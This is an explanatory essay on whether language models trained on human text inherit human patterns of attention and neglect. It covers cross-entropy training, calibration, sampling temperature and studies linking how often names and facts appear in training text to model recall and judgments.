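# Whether models trained on human text inherit human patterns of attention and neglect

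## What it would mean for a model to inherit human neglect

Large language models learn to produce text from an enormous body of human writing, which covers some subjects far more than others. When the Titanic sank in 1912, 1,502 people died. When the Joola, a Senegalese ferry, capsized off the coast of Gambia in 2002, 1,863 died, by the count in AP's *Senegalese mark 10 years since their "Titanic"* (2012). The Titanic has films, museums and shelves of books. Elian Peltier wrote in a 2022 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that little is known about the Joola outside Senegal. Text used to train models therefore mentions the Titanic far more often than the Joola. A model would inherit human neglect if it learned these proportions along with the facts, and so played down or left out whatever people have written little about. Whether models do this matters because many people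 hope AI will notice what humans have missed.

Counts of news coverage suggest that the two ships are not an unusual case. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in US media. The aid organisation CARE (2026) used a count of five million online articles from the first nine months of 2025 to compare coverage of 43 humanitarian crises. Nearly half the articles concerned Gaza, while 1,532 concerned the Central African Republic, where 2.4 million people need aid. The Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don't make headlines* cites a wider comparison, which found a median of more than 1,600 articles per civilian killed in conflict in high-income countries and 17 in low-income ones. Part of that gap is probably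 arithmetic, since a rich country with a handful of such deaths will have a very high ratio even if coverage is ordinary.

"Attention" here means what people notice and write about. It does not refer to the component of the same name in the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### How a model learns from text

A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Models are trained on next-token prediction, the task of guessing which token comes next. At each point in a training passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. For example, if the passage so far is "The Senegalese ferry that capsized in 2002 was the" and the next token is "Joola" (treated here as a single token), the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to "Joola". The penalty is 0.69 for a probability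 of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty has no term for how much a subject matters, but a subject that people mention a thousand times as often gives the model a thousand times as many chances to learn about it.

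The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Most people never use one directly. Developers then do post-training, which covers all training after next-token prediction. They train the model on example answers and reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can remove them like a filter. Post-training may also change which subjects a model brings up, whether or not anyone intended it to.

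Retrieval means letting a model search documents while it answers, so it doesn't rely on its weights alone. Lin reports that retrieval improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent. A model with a search tool can find the Joola's death toll in seconds, but only if something prompts it to search for the Joola.

Lin also separates the probabilities a model has learned from the answer it gives. Suppose a user asks for the name of a shipwreck and the model gives the ferry Joola a probability of 2 per cent. If the product draws answers at random according to those probabilities, the Joola will appear about once in 50 tries. If the product always picks the most likely answer, the Joola will never appear, even though the model has learned about it. One answer is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned something, and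 careful studies ask the same question dozens of times.

### Exposure, salience and magnitude

Exposure is how often a thing is mentioned in a model's training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted it directly for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens for the names and aliases of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, so researchers use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. Across the whole sample, page views tracked exposure well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the same order). Among the names with the lowest exposure, the correlation fell to 0.10. Some drop is expected in a group whose members are all rare, but page views are still least reliable for rarely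 mentioned things, which matter most to the question of neglect.

Salience is how readily a thing comes to a person's mind or turns up in a model's output. Researchers measure it by asking an open question many times and counting how often each topic comes up. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the 92,800 answers into 48 topics.

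Magnitude is the size of a problem by some outside measure, such as deaths or years of healthy life lost. Even deaths are hard to count. The Peace Research Institute Oslo estimated that battle-related deaths in 2022 exceeded 100,000 in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and 81,000 in Ukraine, which dominated the headlines. But Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) describes its own total for the two wars, at least 180,000, as a low estimate, because information from both is scarce and distorted by propaganda. Counting deaths also requires attention, so the figures are likely to be least reliable for the problems that have received the least attention.

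Finally, neglect means that a subject gets little attention relative to its magnitude or merit. By this definition, the Joola sinking was neglected, but a village fête that no newspaper covered was not. Many subjects, such as the rival claims of two inventors or a proposal for economic reform, have no measure comparable to a death toll, so someone has to judge their merit instead. People who disagree about the merit will also disagree about whether there is any neglect for a model to inherit.

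### Four things that inheriting neglect can mean

Take the Joola again. A model might be unable to say what happened to it. It might know the facts and yet, when a user asks it to order shipwrecks by gravity, put the Joola below ships that cost fewer lives. It might rank the ferry correctly and still leave it out of every general history of disasters at sea. Or, as a research agent with a free hand to pick a question about safety at sea, it might never pick overcrowded ferries in West Africa. These are failures of knowledge, of ranking, of raising a matter unasked, and of problem choice. A model can have any one of them without the others. ("Know" and "choose" are shorthand for what a model does under test, and imply nothing about a mind.)

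Of these, plain ignorance is becoming the rarest in the strongest models, at least for anything with a Wikipedia page. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually complete the original passage when given the text up to the crucial word. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth, but it recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the first group and only 63.3 per cent from the second. Letting the model reason before it answered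 narrowed this recall gap without closing it. Models thus tend to store even facts that are rare in the record, but recall them less reliably. The test did not cover subjects without a Wikipedia page, and ignorance of those may still be common.

A ranking has to be judged against a standard. The best-known standard is the burden of disease, because news coverage and research both match it poorly. A model that rated diseases by how much people discuss them would rank them in the wrong order, and anyone could check the error.

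Disputes over inventions show the gap between what models know and what they mention. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 contested inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Russians credit the radio to Alexander Popov, while most others credit Guglielmo Marconi. The models named Popov in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. They named Bell and Newton in 98 to 100 per cent of answers whatever the language. The models therefore knew of Popov but often left him out when asked in other languages. However, a model that can recall a fact in Russian might be unable to recall it in English, which would make the omission a failure of recall and not of emphasis.

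That doubt does not apply to an experiment conducted wholly in English. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as booking agents for customers who never mentioned animals. In one case, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Picking at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and the others between 19 and 40. The researchers then told the models that they worked for a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, without saying which activities were harmful. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 points depending on the model, 48 on average. Most of the models could evidently tell which trips hurt animals, but mostly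 did not act on it until the employer mentioned animals. This increase is stronger evidence than the low starting scores, because the researchers had written the harmful option to be the closest match to each request, and a human agent might well have booked it too.

Problem choice is the hardest of the four to observe, because people nearly always supply the problem. Lin mentions AlphaEvolve, a search system built around language models, which worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. This is strong evidence that the system can solve problems, but researchers chose the list, so the results don't show which problems it would have picked.

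### What would count as evidence

Most things that people rarely write about don't merit more coverage. If a model's output rarely mentions a minor football club, the model may be following the written record, or the club may not deserve more attention. A correlation between exposure and behaviour is not enough to establish which. Mozafari and colleagues had models judge which of two names was more popular, and the larger model's ranking correlated with exposure at 0.80. But how often people mention something is close to a correct measure of its popularity, so the result links the models' judgments to the training text without showing that they neglect anything.

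A test for inherited neglect has to compare events of equal magnitude. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) did this for human readers by modelling how peak daily views of English Wikipedia articles on 204 air crashes varied with the number of deaths and the airline's home region. For the same number of deaths, a crash by a North American airline drew about 47 times the views of a crash by an African one. On Spanish Wikipedia, crashes by Latin American airlines drew the most views for a given number of deaths, 48 times as many as African ones and 5 times as many as North American ones. Deaths and region together explained only 28 per cent of the variation in peak views on English Wikipedia, so the ratios are rough averages.

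For a language model the equivalent would be

salience = *a* + *b* × log(magnitude) + *c* × log(exposure)

where salience is how often the model mentions a thing, or how high it rates it. The number *b* captures how far the model responds to the size of a problem, and *c* how far it follows the written record among problems of the same size. Inheritance means a *c* clearly above zero. A *c* near zero, together with a solid *b*, would be evidence against it. The same sum for human writers or readers gives a standard of comparison: a model whose *c* is smaller than theirs has diluted the human pattern, and one whose *c* is larger has exaggerated it. One trap is that a poor measure of magnitude leaves some of the real differences in size for exposure to pick up, and then *c* comes out too high. As the figures tend to be poorest for neglected subjects, this is a standing risk.

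The travel test shows how hard it is to meet this standard. Brazilek and colleagues found that agents avoided a harmful activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, which has drawn concentrated criticism, scored 83 per cent, while a marine park in Orlando, which also involves captive sea animals, scored 1 per cent. This looks like inheritance, but there were only 13 scenarios, the publicity figures came from news, searches and Wikipedia instead of training text, and the absolute amount of criticism predicted the choices only weakly. No one measured how much each activity harms the animals either, and the most harmful practices may attract the most criticism because of that harm.

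A model can also neglect things for reasons that have little to do with exposure. In the climate study by Peter and colleagues, post-training and larger size together multiplied the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy by about 45, compared with base versions of the same model families, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. Base and post-trained versions start from the same body of text, so the proportions in that text cannot explain a change between them, but the preferences of the people who wrote and rated the example answers might. Researchers therefore need to test the base model as well to find where a neglect came from, though Lin is right that they should test the finished product, with its instructions and search tools in place, to find out what users get.

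The evidence comes in different forms, each with a usual weakness. Researchers can derive from theory what next-token prediction should do to rare views, but the assumptions are simpler than any real model. Counts in training text measure exposure directly, but mostly for open models, and they show only correlations. Training experiments can establish causes, but they tend to be small because they are expensive. Audits of commercial models across languages, regions and social groups reveal gaps but do little to explain them. When researchers test a model's judgment of how serious problems are, the answers can shift with the wording, and the standard for scoring them depends on value judgments. Studies of what models cite and propose in science are hard to interpret because merit may take years to show. Models trained only on old texts allow a fair test of foresight if no later knowledge has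 leaked in, but they are usually weak. Trials of remedies often measure success on the narrow task for which the remedy was designed. Self-play and verifiable rewards allow models to learn from something other than human text, but chiefly where a machine can check the answer. Reported cases in which AI found something people had overlooked are the most vivid evidence but also the most selective, because few people write up searches that found nothing.

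## What next-token prediction implies about common and rare views

Mathematically, a language model trained to predict the next word gets the best score by giving each view the share it has in the training text, so the training objective alone does not favor common ones. The pull toward common views comes mainly from how products pick an answer, how much a model can store, and how people phrase their questions. Many people argue instead that training itself pushes models toward consensus, because the likeliest next word is the one most people would write. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, write that next-token prediction "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers". If they are right, models will neglect rare views more than human authors do, and better training text will only partly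 help.

### What the training objective rewards

Suppose nine in ten authors who write about a question answer A and one in ten answers B, and treat each answer as a single token. If a model gives B a probability of *q* and A the rest, its average penalty over all these authors is

loss = −0.9 × ln(1 − *q*) − 0.1 × ln(*q*)

This average is the cross-entropy loss. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

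| Probability the model gives to B | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.441 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.001 | 0.692 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.1, which is B's share of the text. A model that gives B a probability of 0.001 has about the same loss as one that gives it 0.5. If a model gave B a probability of 0, its loss would be infinite.

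The same holds for any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a general formula in which the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, the constant is 0.325, which no model can avoid because the writers disagree. Lowering the model's probability for B to 0.01 adds about 0.14 to the loss.

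A model that perfectly matches its training text still inherits the text's patterns of attention and neglect. If the text mentions the Titanic a thousand times as often as the Joola, so will the model. In the equation from the previous section, it would have the same *c* as human writers. It would also repeat their mistakes, so if B is true and A is a popular mistake, the model will still state A nine times in ten.

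### How closely real models match the text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training should bring real models near this ideal in at least one respect, calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are correct. If a model is too confident in the answers it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly and the rest up to compensate would lower the loss, and this change is simple enough that training should find it. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

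Multiple-choice answers are single letters, but most other answers can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore tested calibration over meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. They ran over 650 evaluations on maths and trivia questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Models were also poorly calibrated on maths when they wrote out their reasoning first.

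If next-token prediction suppressed minority answers, base models would be overconfident, and in this test they mostly weren't. This is decent but indirect evidence against the claim. The test compares confidence with correctness, mainly for the top answer, and does not compare a model's answers to a disputed question with the share of writers on each side.

Some evidence suggests that a real model's probabilities don't match its training text, so a match shouldn't be assumed without checking. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) found that models concentrate probability on a few tokens even in tasks where every valid answer should be equally likely. Some of this could be faithful copying, since people don't choose evenly among equally good answers either.

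### How products pick an answer

A clearer pull toward the common view comes after training, when a system can either draw answers at random or pick the likeliest. Most systems control this with a setting called temperature. In the standard formula, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*t*, where *t* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, B keeps its 10 per cent. At 0.7 it drops to about 4 per cent, and at 0.5 to about 1 per cent. At zero the model always answers A, even though A's share of the text is only 90 per cent.

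Deployed models draw answers at random by default, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), so a model that always gives the same answer is the extreme case. Developers can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 90 per cent and answer A has at least that probability on its own, answer B is never drawn. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such methods systematically remove tokens that are rare but correct.

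Developers have a reason to cut off the tail of unlikely tokens, because a model's estimates are least reliable there. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that the quality of generated text falls when the spread of probabilities is too wide or too narrow. But in the experiments in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, cutting the tail did not improve accuracy on school maths or multiple-choice knowledge questions at temperatures of 0.7 or 1, except in models whose output tended to collapse without it. For stable models, it risked losing rare answers without improving accuracy on those tests.

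The effect compounds when a long answer covers several questions. If authors split 9 to 1 on each of ten questions, and their views on one don't depend on their views on the others, only 35 per cent of them would hold the majority view on all ten. A model that always gives the most likely answer would give the majority view on all ten, and so would be more conventional than most of the people whose writing it was trained on.

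Avoiding errors can also reduce variety. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer who trains a model strongly to avoid false statements may therefore also make it omit some unusual true ones.

### Rare subjects and limited capacity

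The 9-to-1 example assumes that the model has learned the split, which depends on how often the question comes up. Erasing B raises the loss by about 0.14 nats each time, but if the question accounts for one in a million predictions, that adds only 0.00000014 to the average loss. A model with limited capacity can usually reduce its loss more by storing something else.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much a model learns can change abruptly with how common the facts are in its training text. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could complete facts from them. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none, even though each one had appeared about 3,000 times. Above 30 per cent, its accuracy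 began to climb. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their size, which means leaving out facts that fall below a certain frequency. When they removed half the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often, a larger model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37 per cent.

The threshold falls quickly as models grow. In these experiments, it was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. This fits the finding that the strongest commercial models have stored nearly every Wikipedia fact that researchers have tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the threshold to estimate the size of models from the obscurity of the facts they know.

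Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues explain in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) how small models lose rare material. In their simplified network, a feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. A network with room for a hundred features keeps the hundred with the highest utility. A small network learns something from a rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next rare example arrives. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only weak updates, and the network retains what it learned from the rare example. To test this in language models, they trained versions of OLMo with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and added artificial tasks to the training text, such as comparing two tokens by a hidden order. The tasks appeared at rates from roughly a thousand examples per batch to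 one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the infrequent ones.

Models also learn infrequent tokens well after common ones, according to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026). But experiments in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) suggest that models get better at memorising as training goes on. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones, and in one test the largest model learned some of them from a single appearance. Being mentioned rarely is therefore a smaller disadvantage than a simple count of training updates would suggest.

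Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so even a very large model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20 per cent or more of them wrong.

Training itself does favour what is common, in the sense of what is mentioned many times in absolute terms. An unpopular view on a much-discussed question may appear a hundred thousand times, well above the threshold. A small model could miss an undisputed fact about a village because only five authors ever wrote about it. In that case, according to the survey on long-tail knowledge, the model can often lower its loss by predicting something generic, such as giving an obscure ferry the history of a typical one.

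### How the prompt changes the odds

A model learns a probability for B that depends on the context, and the 9-to-1 split is an average over contexts that may differ greatly. Suppose a tenth of the texts on the question are specialist articles, of which 55 per cent give answer B, while only 5 per cent of the general articles do. B's overall share is still 10 per cent. A model that gives B 10 per cent everywhere has a loss of 0.325 nats, but one that gives B its actual share in each kind of text has a loss of 0.247. The training objective therefore rewards learning which kinds of writer tend to give which answer.

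The wording of a question therefore affects the answer a user gets. A casual question resembles the general articles and produces B 5 per cent of the time. A question written with a specialist's vocabulary and care raises that to 55 per cent, so even a product that always picks the likeliest answer will give B. The language in which a question is asked can also act as a cue, as it did with Popov and the radio.

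Conditioning can only bring out what some group of authors wrote. Prompting a model to write like a specialist won't help if specialists neglect the subject as much as everyone else, and it will make an outsider's view rarer if the profession rejects that view. The user also has to know which context the prompt should imitate, which is hard when looking for something they have never heard of.

Asking a model for something unusual often doesn't work. While building the test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, researchers asked GPT-5 to write questions about facts in seven tiers of obscurity. About 82 per cent of its questions fell in the two easiest tiers, regardless of how the instructions described the difficulty. Sourati and colleagues report a similar problem with opinions. Models can imitate the views of other groups on request, but the results often miss the real spread of views within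 a group or capture only its average.

### When a model can beat the people it learned from

The same sharpening that removes minority views can also remove mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict moves in human chess games, using only games by players rated up to a set maximum. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

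Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the model could not have beaten its sources by matching its data. A model that matches the data plays like the average of its sources, which can't be better than the best of them. Low temperature turns the average into something like a vote. Weak players make different blunders in the same position, so votes for blunders are split and the good move, which gets some votes from nearly everyone, wins. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its sources, probably because those players' moves were less varied.

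Majority voting corrects mistakes only when voters don't tend to make the same ones. If 11 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the figures are roughly 98 and 2 per cent, so when voters share a tendency to err, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

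When a question has many possible answers, the people in a crowd can be much less reliable and their most common answer can still be right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. At zero temperature, the model got over 80 per cent right, because the experts' false beliefs rarely coincided.

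Neglect is usually a shared error. When maritime historians leave out West African ferries, they leave out the same ones, whereas chess players make different blunders. A majority vote among the historians would therefore make the omission more certain. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Abreu and colleagues describe skill selection, another way a model can outperform the people whose text it learns from, which does not need their errors to be independent. It requires people to write more about what they know well. For example, two authors might each be right 90 per cent of the time on their own subject and 30 per cent on the other's, or 60 per cent overall. If each subject's expert writes 80 per cent of the text about it, a model that matches the text will be right 78 per cent of the time, more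 often than either author. If the experts write only 20 per cent, the model will be right 42 per cent of the time. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, with enough experts who kept closely to their own fields, models reached near-perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

This is fairly good for models' knowledge of neglected subjects, since the few people who write about them often know them well. A model asked about the Joola may draw mostly on careful Senegalese reporting. But skill selection only improves answers to direct questions, and doesn't make a model more likely to mention the Joola in a general history.

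The most promising way to find what people have missed is to combine facts that no single author knew together. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. So models can combine separate pieces of human knowledge, at least in a toy world where someone supplies the question. The researchers note that their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

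### Does the objective itself homogenise?

Sourati and colleagues argue that training text overrepresents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, and that the training objective itself smooths over outliers. They argue that people who rely on models then start to write and think like the models, which in turn narrows human culture.

The argument about training text does not depend on the argument about the training objective. If the text is skewed, even a model that matches it perfectly will give users a skewed picture.

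The training loss penalizes a model for smoothing over outliers, so it is wrong to say that the objective smooths over them. The claim is more accurate for a model too small to hold rare material, or a product set to give the likeliest answer. A developer can quickly change a temperature setting, but fixing a flaw in the objective would require a new way of training models. However, Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that raising the temperature fails to restore lost variety. That could happen if post-training had already narrowed the probabilities, for instance because human raters preferred familiar answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise states that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning damage the calibration of base models.

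The feedback step is plausible, and it could happen even with an ideal model. In the example with specialist and general articles, B's share of all writing was 10 per cent. Suppose every author, specialists included, asks a model the question in plain words and publishes the reply. The replies follow the mix of views that goes with plain wording. B's share then falls to 5 per cent because the authors' different starting points are lost, even though the model matches the text perfectly and draws its answers fairly.

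Later models may then train on this text. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) modelled this with simple bell-shaped distributions in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, variety shrinks toward zero. If the original human data stay in the mix and nobody filters the new output, the loss stops early. By a formula they take from earlier work, about 99 per cent of the original variance remains with 200 samples per round. But if developers keep only the output closest to some preferred target, variety shrinks toward zero even with the human data included. This supports the worry about feedback, at least in a simplified setting, but it concerns repeated training on selected machine output and does not show that a single pass over human text has the same effect.

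### What theory cannot settle

The mathematics shows the direction of each effect but not its size in a real product, which depends on temperature, hidden instructions, post-training and the wording of users' prompts. It also cannot show whether a rare view is an overlooked truth or a mistake. Lowering the temperature suppresses both, so whether it helps depends on how often rare views are right, which varies by subject.

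The theory is also weakest for the kinds of neglect that matter most. It works for questions with a fixed list of answers, but a question such as "What are the biggest dangers at sea?" has no such list, and a model's reply depends on what authors tended to write after similar words. The theory fits the choice of which problems to study even less well, because published text mostly records the questions people pursued and contains little about those they passed over. The theory predicts that a base model will inherit human neglect roughly in proportion, but only measurements can show whether a finished product exaggerates or reduces it.

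## Studies that compare model behaviour with counts in the training text

Models recall facts more reliably when their training text mentions them more often, and larger models recall more of the rarely mentioned ones. The effect of these counts on a model's judgments depends on the question. When researchers asked which of two names was more popular, a larger model's answers matched how often its training text mentioned each name more closely than a smaller model's did. When other researchers asked which of two countries was larger, the larger models learned to answer by area, but the small ones never did. Both results come from open models, whose training text researchers can search.

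### Popularity judgments and exposure

Mozafari and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their counts of names in the OLMo models' training text. They randomly drew 5,000 entries for each of five types, such as people and places, from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and kept the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned names of each type. They tested two models trained on the same text, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

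They asked the model to score each name's popularity from 0 to 1000 and, separately, to say which of two names of the same type was more popular. They repeated each comparison several times, using about 4.8 million prompts in all, and combined the answers into a single ranking, much as one can rank chess players from the results of their games.

To compare these rankings with exposure, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the names. If *d* is the difference between a name's positions in two rankings and *n* is the number of names, then

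ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five shipwrecks differ only in the order of the last two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

These are the correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types:

| Ranking | All names | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
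|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The choice of names inflates the overall correlations of 0.737 and 0.795. A model that could tell every famous name from every obscure one, but ordered the names within each group at random, would still have a correlation with exposure of 0.75, because most of the differences in rank are between the two groups. The overall figures therefore show little more than that the models can usually tell the famous from the obscure. Within each group, the correlation is weak to moderate. A sample that included the 4,600 names of each type that fall between the two groups would probably give a correlation between the within-group and overall figures.

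The evidence that the link strengthens with model size is also mixed. The correlation for pairs rose with size in all five types among the most mentioned names, but among the least mentioned, it rose for places, organisations and artworks and fell for people and products. With only 200 names in each group, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.07, so the average rise from 0.283 to 0.308 is weak evidence of an effect of size.

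Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity, but their results don't establish this. They report how strongly exposure correlates with the models' rankings (0.795 for the 32B model) and with Wikipedia page views (0.755), but not how strongly the rankings correlate with page views. Given the two reported figures, the 32B model's missing correlation could be anything from about 0.20 to nearly 1, so the models may well follow page views just as closely as exposure.

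The prompts also supplied the names, so the test could not show which ones a model would bring up on its own. The study does establish that these models' judgments of who and what is well known roughly match their training text.

### Recall of rare facts

Recall is a better test of how much low exposure harms a model, because a question such as where Dante was born has the same right answer however many people have written about it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

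To test whether the documents caused the difference, they deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, because the original model had already failed most of them.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared five collections of text, including Wikipedia and several large sets of web pages. Questions with many relevant documents in one collection tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Adding more text of the same kind would therefore do little to fill the gaps in coverage, and models from different developers probably share many of them.

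Their forecast has proved inaccurate. They extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. No model is close to that size, yet Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, although the models recalled the obscure ones less reliably.

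Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a formula that combines size and frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

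quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, the terms are 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and σ(0.34) is 0.58. The same sum gives these predictions for other cases:

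| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum, while making the literature ten times larger adds 0.46, so by this formula the larger model makes up for a literature about 1,600 times smaller. Larger models also recalled less prominent papers within a topic. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

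The smallest models filled gaps with common names and titles. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave nine political science references, eight of them to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B gave an author called Smith for all 24 topics.

The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in quality, so it is a rough guide. The number of catalogued works is only a proxy for exposure, and it also reflects how many real papers there are to cite. A model asked for ten references on rural school dropout, where there are few, could score badly even if each of those papers were as well known as the average paper on climate change. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but in a test that excluded Smith's own ratings, the service never passed an invented reference as real.

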